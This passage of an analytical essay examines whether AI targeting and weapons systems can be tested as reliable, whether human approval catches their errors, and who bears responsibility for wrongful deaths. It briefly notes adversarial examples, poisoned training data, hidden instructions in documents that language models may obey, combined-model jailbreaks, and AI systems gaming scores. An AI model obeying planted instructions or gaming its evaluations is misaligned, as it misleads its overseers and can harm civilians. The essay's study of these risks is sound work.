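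Manson also reports that Maven sometimes spotted people in video whom human screeners had missed. Later systems based on it have done less well on board drones. Engineers trained some of them on Chinese warships, and they could sometimes recognise a destroyer, but Manson says that automatic target recognition has not yet succeeded on these aircraft. Part of the trouble was that the software arrived late and was difficult to fit to many kinds of drone.

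Mistakes in planning are harder to count than mistakes in recognition. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, software drew up plans of attack with errors such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather (Breaking Defense, 2025). An officer involved expected later versions to make fewer errors. To test for the sensor error, a test designer has to know that the weather affects the sensor, and each new plan may depend on a different fact of that kind.

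### What the newest models get wrong

AI has improved greatly since most of those trials, so old accuracy figures may understate what a new system could do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent of answers right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models longer to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

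Each group of questions started from one that at least one leading model had failed, so the results overstate how often models fail on everyday questions. The models are also general-purpose systems, and a small classifier trained only on ships might identify them more consistently. But a weapon that looks at a vehicle repeatedly as it approaches needs to identify it correctly and consistently, and a score from a single try doesn't show how often a system fails to do that.

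Consistency doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes an image of several people around a light aircraft in a hangar. The open access panels show that they are a crew preparing it. Three recent models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each said on all three attempts that the people were visitors, so asking again would not have helped. Elorian chose its published examples to show failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. Still, telling a working crew from bystanders is close to what the law of war requires of an attacker.

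AI agents bring further trouble, because each step depends on the one before. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service work and on research tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and deliberately made some tools fail. For consistency, they scored each task by

(2p − 1)²

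where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since its users at least know what to expect. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

Accuracy rose a good deal over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents coped well with broken tools but could still fail when someone rephrased a request. Their estimates of their own success became noticeably more accurate on average, but they did not always get better at telling which tasks they had got wrong. An agent that gives every task a 70 per cent chance of success and succeeds at 70 per cent of them is accurate on average, but its estimates can't help anyone find the failures. The tests did not include interference by an enemy, so conditions in war would probably be harder. The researchers concluded that an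 agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

They also kept safety out of their overall score, because averages hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. A customer-service agent fails both when it misspells a name and when it refunds the wrong person, and an army would need to know which kind of failure to expect from a system before buying it. The paper adds that evaluation results can change with the choice of tasks and judge.

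In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence continuously and offer options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether anyone could keep such a promise. They found that the practices depend on eight assumptions, such as that a system behaves similarly in similar cases, and that all eight hold less well for agents.

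Testers normally sort cases into groups and try one from each. Suppose an agent moves a maintenance unit between support areas one day, and on another day moves the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester could file both under "reassigns a unit", try the first, and approve the second without testing it. Testing a system's parts separately may not help. In one experiment the paper cites, two models each complied with less than 3 per cent of harmful requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time.

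Richard and colleagues think the test record could still support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission or that its results vary by no more than a measured amount from run to run, once the methods for checking those claims mature. They would also give test evidence an expiry date. Their argument is based on public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and on the way agents work, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The study leaves out ordinary classifiers, so its conclusions apply to software that advises a headquarters but much less to a missile seeker that recognises one model of tank.

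### Narrow tasks and simple overrides

Testing is much easier when the task is narrow, as in missile defence. A ship's gun looks for something small and fast that is heading for the ship. Few harmless objects behave like that, so one that does is probably a threat, and the navy can practise by firing at realistic targets. These guns generally follow written rules, so they are better evidence that narrow tasks make testing easier than that machine learning is reliable, but a learned component doing the same job would have the same advantages.

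However, a system designed for a narrow task also has to be used in narrow conditions. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified the aircraft as missiles. Patriot was built for missile defence too, but there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles over Iraq.

A military can sometimes narrow an algorithm's task by choosing where to fight. Manson describes an argument among American planners that in a war with China they could declare an area of sea hostile and give civilian ships time to leave. An algorithm that can detect a ship but not identify it might then be good enough. This works by changing the mix of objects in front of the sensor, as in the calculation about the town. It fails if a fishing boat with a broken radio is still in the area. An Air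 Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* also favours narrow uses, but because people still have a good sense of what the right answer should look like.

Engineers can also put a simple program in charge of a complicated one. The learned part proposes an action, and a short program with readable rules blocks any action that would break a limit. The rules might stop the drone from leaving a certain rectangle, flying below 100 metres, firing after six in the evening or firing more than four missiles. The engineers then have to check a few hundred lines of code instead of millions of weights. They can often prove that the limits hold for every possible output of the learned part, without running 30,000 trials. They still need to trust the clock, the altimeter and the navigation system.

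Programs of this type already work. Since 2014, many American F-16s have carried software that compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the software rolls it upright and climbs. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The same rule could override a learned autopilot instead of a human pilot.

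*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes another case. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grabs debris in space, then deliberately introduced faults, which their monitoring software detected. But the physical hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. The report still considers assuring autonomous systems an unresolved problem.

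An override can enforce limits on things that instruments measure directly, such as position, height and time. It can't enforce "fire only at fighters", because it would have to rely on the learned part to recognise a fighter. Arkin's ethical governor had the same weakness. Overrides therefore limit how much harm a weapon's mistakes can do, but they don't make those mistakes less likely. If a drone limited to four missiles starts to confuse buses with tanks, it can attack at most four buses.

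### The X-62A flights

The best public evidence that a learned system can perform a dangerous military task in the real world comes from the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software could fly it. From December 2022, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the US Air Force used it to test programs that had learned air combat in simulators. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within about 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the learned software off, but DARPA said in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights.

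These flights are evidence against the idea that a system trained in simulation must fail in the real world. They also show a sensible way to handle the differences between simulation and real flight: the team worked up to the dogfights in stages and kept changing the software as it learned from each flight. According to DARPA, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights.

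Those changes weaken the flights as statistical evidence, because the team was testing a series of different programs. Even if one program had made all 21 flights without a fault, the testers could conclude only that it failed on fewer than about 1 flight in 7. In addition, the opponent was a colleague who followed agreed rules, nobody fired a real weapon, and the software did not have to decide whether the other aircraft was an enemy. The flights are strong evidence for letting learned software steer an aircraft when a pilot can take over, but they provide little evidence about letting it choose targets.

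### What has changed since 2018

Researchers have made uneven progress on the defects that EFF wanted them to solve first.

| Defect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Not fixed, though defences make attacks harder |
| Poisoned training data | Not fixed, and agents that keep notes give attackers another way in |
| Errors on unfamiliar inputs | Reduced by wider training and faster retraining |
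| Poor estimates of certainty | Partly fixed, as averages have improved more than the ability to spot particular errors |
| Gaming the score | Not fixed |

Researchers have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, but progress has been slow. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported a record for defending a classifier on a standard collection of small photographs, but their model still got about a quarter of the images wrong under attack. Language models have a related weakness. An attacker can hide instructions in a document, and a model reading it for information may obey them.

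EFF's standard therefore implies that militaries should keep waiting to use any classifier that an enemy can try to fool. That standard is stricter than some weapons need. A torpedo used in an empty part of the ocean can have most of these defects without endangering many civilians, while a drone hunting individual fighters in a town would be dangerous even if researchers fixed all but one of them.

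Comparing how systems perform in tests and in combat could settle much of the disagreement. An independent tester would freeze one version of a system, specify where and against which targets the army may use it, and publish the highest error rate to expect. The tester would choose trial conditions at random from that specification, and a separate team would try to fool the system. The army would then carry it in combat, at first only recording what it would have attacked, while investigators established what each object really was. If the errors stayed below the published limit for several systems, and for months after the enemy had begun to adapt, it would be hard to maintain that tests can't establish reliability for weapons of that kind. If systems repeatedly passed and then did much worse in the field, people who advise waiting would have to say what other evidence could show that a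 system is ready. No armed force is known to have published such a comparison.

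## Whether a human who approves targets catches the machine's errors

If an army can't show in advance that a system is reliable, it can still have a person approve each target the system proposes. Asaro, Amodei and the Pentagon's directive all rely on human judgment somewhere in the process. How much protection human approval gives depends on how often the person rejects the system's mistaken targets.

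### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer may approve a strike on a bus because the software labelled it a troop carrier, or may overlook a school beside the target because no warning appeared on the screen.

Both mistakes are more likely when a reviewer has little time or many targets to check. An hour divided among sixty targets leaves one minute for each. A reviewer also needs something to check the machine against. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine a program that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The reviewer watches the video, sees no weapon and does not proceed. A reviewer given only the word "threat" and a score could not have noticed the error.

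People also check less when the machine is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more of these mistakes with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People tend to stop looking for errors that rarely appear, so the few that remain get through more easily.

The opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, is to reject advice that is better than one's own judgment. A person who can overrule a machine can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which Arkin also cited. The crew overruled the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the airliner as civilian.

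### Experiments with aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with some of the features hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers told them the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, either well tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

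People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, those who knew a moderate amount 25 per cent, and those who knew most 16 per cent. People who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. These figures show who relies on algorithms but can't identify who is misled by them, because switching is the right choice when the advice is correct.

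The later study by Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes directly in military participants. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The study compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

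This is good news for armed forces, but the task was easier than reviewing real targets. Everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer who approves targets often sees the machine's answer first. The 8 per cent covers only cadets who abandoned a correct answer, so it leaves out any who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm. The survey took about 12 minutes and earned a small course bonus, conditions very different from a night shift in a war. The civilians took part in 2022, when fewer people had used AI, so West Point's training may not explain the whole gap.

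Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all trials, but many of these "rejections" were probably agreement, because they counted anyone who did not switch as rejecting the advice. Four of the nine kinds of round included an algorithm's advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 such trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and matched the advice.

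### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automation bias can also occur with machines that don't learn. For example, the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq classified objects using rules engineers wrote.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported the following year that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria covered such missiles worldwide and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused more on recognising threats than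 false alarms. The battery was also short of communications equipment, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them the aircraft was friendly.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more control. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid, in units that normally defaulted to the automated settings.

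The Tornado's crew died because the operators had a minute to decide, had only one source of information and were used to trusting it. Iraq fired few missiles, so the number of targets was not the problem. Investigators could at least read the faulty criteria afterwards and recommend narrower ones, which they could not have done with a learned classifier.

### Lavender

In April 2024 +972 Magazine and the Guardian, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israeli intelligence was using a program called Lavender to find suspected militants in Gaza. The program marked tens of thousands of people, mostly as low-ranking members of Hamas's military wing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*. According to Ynetnews, the sources said that officers had checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions, concluded that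 90 per cent were accurate and approved the program's extensive use.

+972 Magazine reported that an officer might spend about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said they mostly used the time to confirm that the target was a man, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their accounts. If their accounts are true, this check could catch Lavender's mistakes only when it had marked a woman. Even an alert officer would have passed a man who shared a fighter's name or had been given a fighter's old phone.

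The Israeli military (IDF) denied this in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and that information systems are "merely tools for analysts". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on members of terrorist organisations, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reproduces this wording. The Washington Times (2024) reported that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the IDF's own restrictions. The IDF also said that it strikes only military targets and military operatives, follows the rules on proportionality and precautions, assesses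 the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, and thoroughly examines exceptional incidents. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that cross-references sources can still rank people by suspicion, and a directive requiring an independent examination does not show how long officers spent on one. Opinio Juris notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But outsiders can't fully check the reports without access to the systems, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute.

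Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the story of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept, which would make the errors more a matter of policy than of inattentive reviewers. Some of the harm was certainly a matter of policy if another allegation is true. One source told the Guardian of being authorised to kill 15 to 20 civilians to reach a low-ranking target (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2024), and catching every one of Lavender's mistakes would not have changed that number.

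### The war with Iran

American forces used the Maven Smart System heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. At a conference on 12 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to do it. Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to press reports summarised by The Decoder.

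On that first day a missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the number at 175 or more. An official told NPR that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

Air Force Times reported that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the same compound, but that a wall separated them by 2016. Officers at Central Command set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a preliminary finding reported by the New York Times and cited by Futurism. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in a 2019 note, but nobody involved in the strike saw it, according to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles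 Times reporting.

AI's role in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is still unsettled. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the site had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and blamed the analysts who failed to update it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, but his view was not the result of an inquiry.

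Both reports could be true if Maven drew on the same outdated entry as the analysts. The software would then have repeated a human mistake, and anyone who checked its recommendation against the database would have found a match. Albergotti writes that people normally recheck planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images if something seems odd, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to request one. An internet search would have been a better check than rechecking the file, because the school had its own website.

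The Pentagon had also cut back the staff most likely to make such a search. In 2025 it ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Nobody has shown that a full team would have examined this target, but unlike the people who compiled the list, who were looking for bases, its members would have been looking for schools.

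Since the strike, the military and Palantir, which makes Maven, have changed the system so that it flags inconsistencies in the intelligence and helps analysts tell whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the targeting process. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report, says officials stress that commanders decide on strikes and that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. Maven also cannot correct the military's main databases, so an outdated entry will stay until a person acts on the warning. Still, software that reads public sources could have caught this error, and AI would then be checking people's work instead of the reverse.

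### A thousand proposed targets

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 10 per cent of them are wrong. If reviewers catch a share c of the errors, the number of wrong targets they approve is

1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − c)

The table assumes that they never reject a correct target.

| Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
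| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 82% | 18 | 2.0% |
| 92% | 8 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |

The rows for 82 and 92 per cent correspond to the civilians and the cadets in the aircraft experiment. Even if officers at war did as well as the cadets, they would approve eight attacks on the wrong person or building.

Good review takes time. One officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can review all 1,000 in under six hours. At half an hour each, the same list takes 500 hours, or a day's work for 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A large military can assign 63 people to the job, but it may have bought the software to need fewer. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to handle 1,000 targets in one shift, each target would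 get less than ten minutes of one person's time, including the choice of weapon.

More time does not help reviewers catch errors that their information doesn't reveal. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong targets come from outdated entries in a database that the reviewers also rely on. Even perfectly attentive reviewers would catch only the other 40, and adding more reviewers with the same screen would not help. A new source of information, such as a recent photograph or a list of schools, could allow them to catch the remaining 60.

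A more accurate machine may still reduce the harm, even if its users become careless. If 1 per cent of the targets are wrong and reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, they approve 8 wrong targets per 1,000. If 10 per cent are wrong and reviewers catch four-fifths of the errors, they approve 20. But if the army uses the faster system to attack 5,000 targets instead of 1,000, reviewers approve 40 wrong targets instead of 8. Whether automation bias cancels out the gain from better software therefore depends heavily on how many more attacks the software makes possible.

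### When approval is a real check

Approval protects people when the reviewer could realistically reach a different answer from the machine. The reviewer needs evidence that did not come through the machine or its database, and enough time to examine it. It also helps if reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. Reviewers must also be free to refuse, because an officer who has to explain every refusal to a general, but never an approval, will soon approve nearly everything.

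These conditions are easier to meet for a building that an army has watched for months than for a missile a minute away. If operators have no time for a real check, as with the Patriot crews, requiring their approval mostly adds someone to blame for mistakes. It would be more useful to narrow what the weapon may attack and to test it as though nobody were supervising it.

An army can measure whether its reviewers catch errors by adding targets it knows are wrong to their queue, with a safeguard to prevent attacks on those targets. Airport security services test their staff similarly, by adding false images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage. The planted targets should include some with outdated records as well as obvious blunders, and should be rare enough that reviewers do not expect them. An army could also give some reviewers the machine's recommendation and others only the underlying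 evidence, then compare how many wrong targets each group approves.

Deaths and injuries are harder to interpret, because they can increase when commanders order more strikes or loosen their rules. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI in targeting reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm increased. The Somali record can't show how well anyone reviewed the targets.

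The share of proposals that reviewers reject is more informative, and armies could publish it without revealing individual targets. If later investigation shows that 10 per cent of a system's proposals are wrong, and reviewers reject only 2 per cent of all proposals, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. A high rejection rate is less conclusive, because reviewers may be rejecting correct proposals.

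## Who is responsible when a learning system kills the wrong person

Some errors will get past both the testers and the people who approve targets. If a soldier shoots a nurse, investigators can ask what the soldier saw and intended, but if a learning system kills her, they may find that nobody intended or foresaw the attack. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine does harm and no person deserves the blame.

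Suppose an army buys a drone that circles over a road and attacks military lorries. Its maker trained and tested the recognition model in northern Europe, where ambulances are low white vans, and then froze the weights. The army sends the drone to a dry region where hospitals have converted old army lorries into ambulances, painted tan with a red crescent on each side. From above, the camera shows a tan box on a lorry chassis. The model scores it as a military lorry at 96 per cent, above the threshold for an attack, and the drone destroys it, killing the driver, a nurse and a patient. No part malfunctioned, and nobody intended to hit an ambulance.

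### Knowledge and control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. He argued that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual helps to show who had this knowledge and control, because it describes what the machine will do. Anyone who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for that behaviour, and the maker is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, people who burn down their houses while using a candle are normally to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

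Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that learns. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so its maker could not have predicted the delay. A mathematician might prove that the average waiting time will eventually reach a minimum, but a lift that learns by trial and error has to make errors along the way. Matthias did not think good statistics solved the problem either, because we can know that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance and still not know who is responsible for the delay.

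The loss of control is smallest with written rules, larger with a trained network and largest with a machine that learns during use. Matthias did not think society would give up such machines, so he wanted a way to deal with the responsibility gap in morality and law.

Matthias's argument only partly fits the ambulance case. The maker did not know that the model would misread the region's ambulances, but the weights were frozen, so the maker could have found out by testing the model on a few photographs of them. Matthias himself allowed that a lift maker might be responsible for selling its lifts without a proper warning. His argument is stronger for a weapon that keeps learning after launch.

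### The programmer, the commander and the machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war. He held that a war can be just only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argued, the attacker treats its enemies "like vermin", and bereaved families never learn who killed their relatives or why. He imagined an aircraft, guided by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considered three candidates for blame in the AI's case and rejected them all.

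If the programmers warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thought this comparison worked for existing weapons but would fail as machines began to choose their own targets. The commander's orders would then influence the attack without determining it, and at some point punishing the commander would be unfair.

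Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people take seriously. Sparrow doubted that any machine ever would. If one did, its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow's objection. But in the ambulance case, the army could only scrap or retrain the drone, and neither would mean much to the nurse's family.

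Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but are too young to bear the blame. He concluded that using the machines would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who took the blame.

The ambulance drone is much simpler than Sparrow's aircraft. It has no reasons of its own, so by his account it belongs with artillery and the commander is responsible. But gunners have tables showing how widely shells scatter at each range, and a commander can compare the scatter with the distance to a hospital. Nobody gave this commander a table of the model's errors on local vehicles, although the army could have found out how the weapon would behave.

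### War crimes and command

A prosecutor would have to prove intent. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally attack medical vehicles that properly display the red cross or red crescent. Normally the defendant must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The commander meant to destroy military lorries. A human gunner who honestly mistook the ambulance for a military lorry would have the same defence, so the law already leaves no one criminally liable for some wrongful deaths.

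Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, separates hard cases, in which nobody acted with intent or carelessness, from easy ones, such as an engineer programming a weapon to hunt civilians. The engineer is using the weapon as a tool, and IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long had rules for people who do wrong by directing others.

Recklessness lies between intent and carelessness. It means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, but the usual Rome Statute standard seems to require near certainty. The difference matters for learned systems, because their users may know how often they fail without knowing when. Suppose a commander sends out 200 drones, each with a 2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong vehicle.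 If their errors are independent, the chance that none of them does so is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

A commander who launches many drones can be 98 per cent confident that any given one will hit the right vehicle, yet equally confident that at least one will hit the wrong vehicle. No international court has had to decide whether knowing this amounts to knowing that an unlawful strike will happen.

Commanders can also be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they fail to prevent or punish them. This rule is hard to apply to a learning drone because a drone can't commit a crime, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Liability also depends on what the commander knew. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses the appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges rejected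 negligence as a basis for this liability and required that the commander had information giving notice of offences. The Rome Statute also covers military commanders who "should have known", but Malik and colleagues note that a system acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm.

If headquarters receives a report that the drones have hit an ambulance, and they fly again the next morning with the same model, the commander can no longer claim ignorance. A prosecutor might then find it easier to charge the commander with launching an unlawful attack than with failing to control a subordinate.

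### The state and the manufacturer

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. As Malik and colleagues explain, this makes it unnecessary to ask who or what carried out an attack, so a government can't avoid responsibility by saying that the drone acted on its own. The nurse's family would still have to show that the attack broke the law. They could argue that the army failed to do everything feasible to verify its targets because it never checked what the local ambulances looked like. They would also need a court to hear the case, and governments are generally immune in other countries' courts. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) observes that the law of war binds states but has no binding forum.

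After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, the United States agreed in a 1996 settlement to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. An American appeals court had already dismissed a suit by relatives against the government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states responsible for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if no individual had criminal intent. The families in the ambulance case could then seek compensation without finding a guilty person. But a rich state might treat these payments as an ordinary cost of war.

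A manufacturer can be liable for selling a defective product or for failing to warn of a danger. The drone's maker may have done both by leaving the region's vehicles out of the training pictures and not saying so. But under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, an American military contractor has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A requirement for "95 per cent accuracy on military lorries" is less precise than it sounds, because a model can meet it in northern Europe and fail elsewhere.

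*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) describes two imaginary purchases that went wrong in this way. In one, a security agency buys radar software for detecting drones. The maker has trained it only on fixed-wing drones, and it misses one with rotors. In the other, an army asks for 85 per cent accuracy. The manufacturer trains its system only on clear-weather data, and an employee manipulates the accuracy figure. When the army later asks how the company developed the model, the company refuses to say, citing trade secrets. A hailstorm then triggers a false alarm, and the commander responds at the wrong moment and loses the base.

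Janssens and Middeldorp think governments, not the officers in the field, are responsible for demanding this information. They suggest that makers register their research design, including later updates, so that buyers can see which data an accuracy figure is based on. In the ambulance case, a buyer who read such a register could have noticed that every picture came from northern Europe.

Outside war, the law may already cover more than these arguments assume. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) warns that ethicists tend to underestimate how far existing rules such as product liability can reach. A new European Union directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI agent's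 unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk of using one. In negligence cases, courts ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. The system's maker could have predicted that the model might misread unfamiliar vehicles, although nobody could have predicted the strike on this particular ambulance. Even so, the Vincennes case suggests that families would struggle to bring such a claim over a killing in war.

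### Blame for fielding the weapon

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. The commander in the ambulance case could not choose which vehicle the drone hit, but could have kept the drone on the ground. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) also denies that responsibility gaps exist. If a machine does harm, the paper argues, either nobody is to blame or people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame.

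*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) compares responsibility for a killing by a machine to responsibility for a drunk-driving crash. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid the crash when it happens, but is still to blame for getting into the car. The person at fault may also be far from the accident, like someone who sabotages another person's brakes. A general who sends a machine to kill in order to escape punishment is likewise to blame for choosing to use it that way.

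This reply works well when people could have foreseen the danger. Wood and Rebera accept that using an opaque system can be negligent for that reason, but they add that opacity may keep users from knowing which mistakes are possible. A careful commander might ground the drone in fog and at night because those are familiar problems, but not think to ask about the shape of an ambulance.

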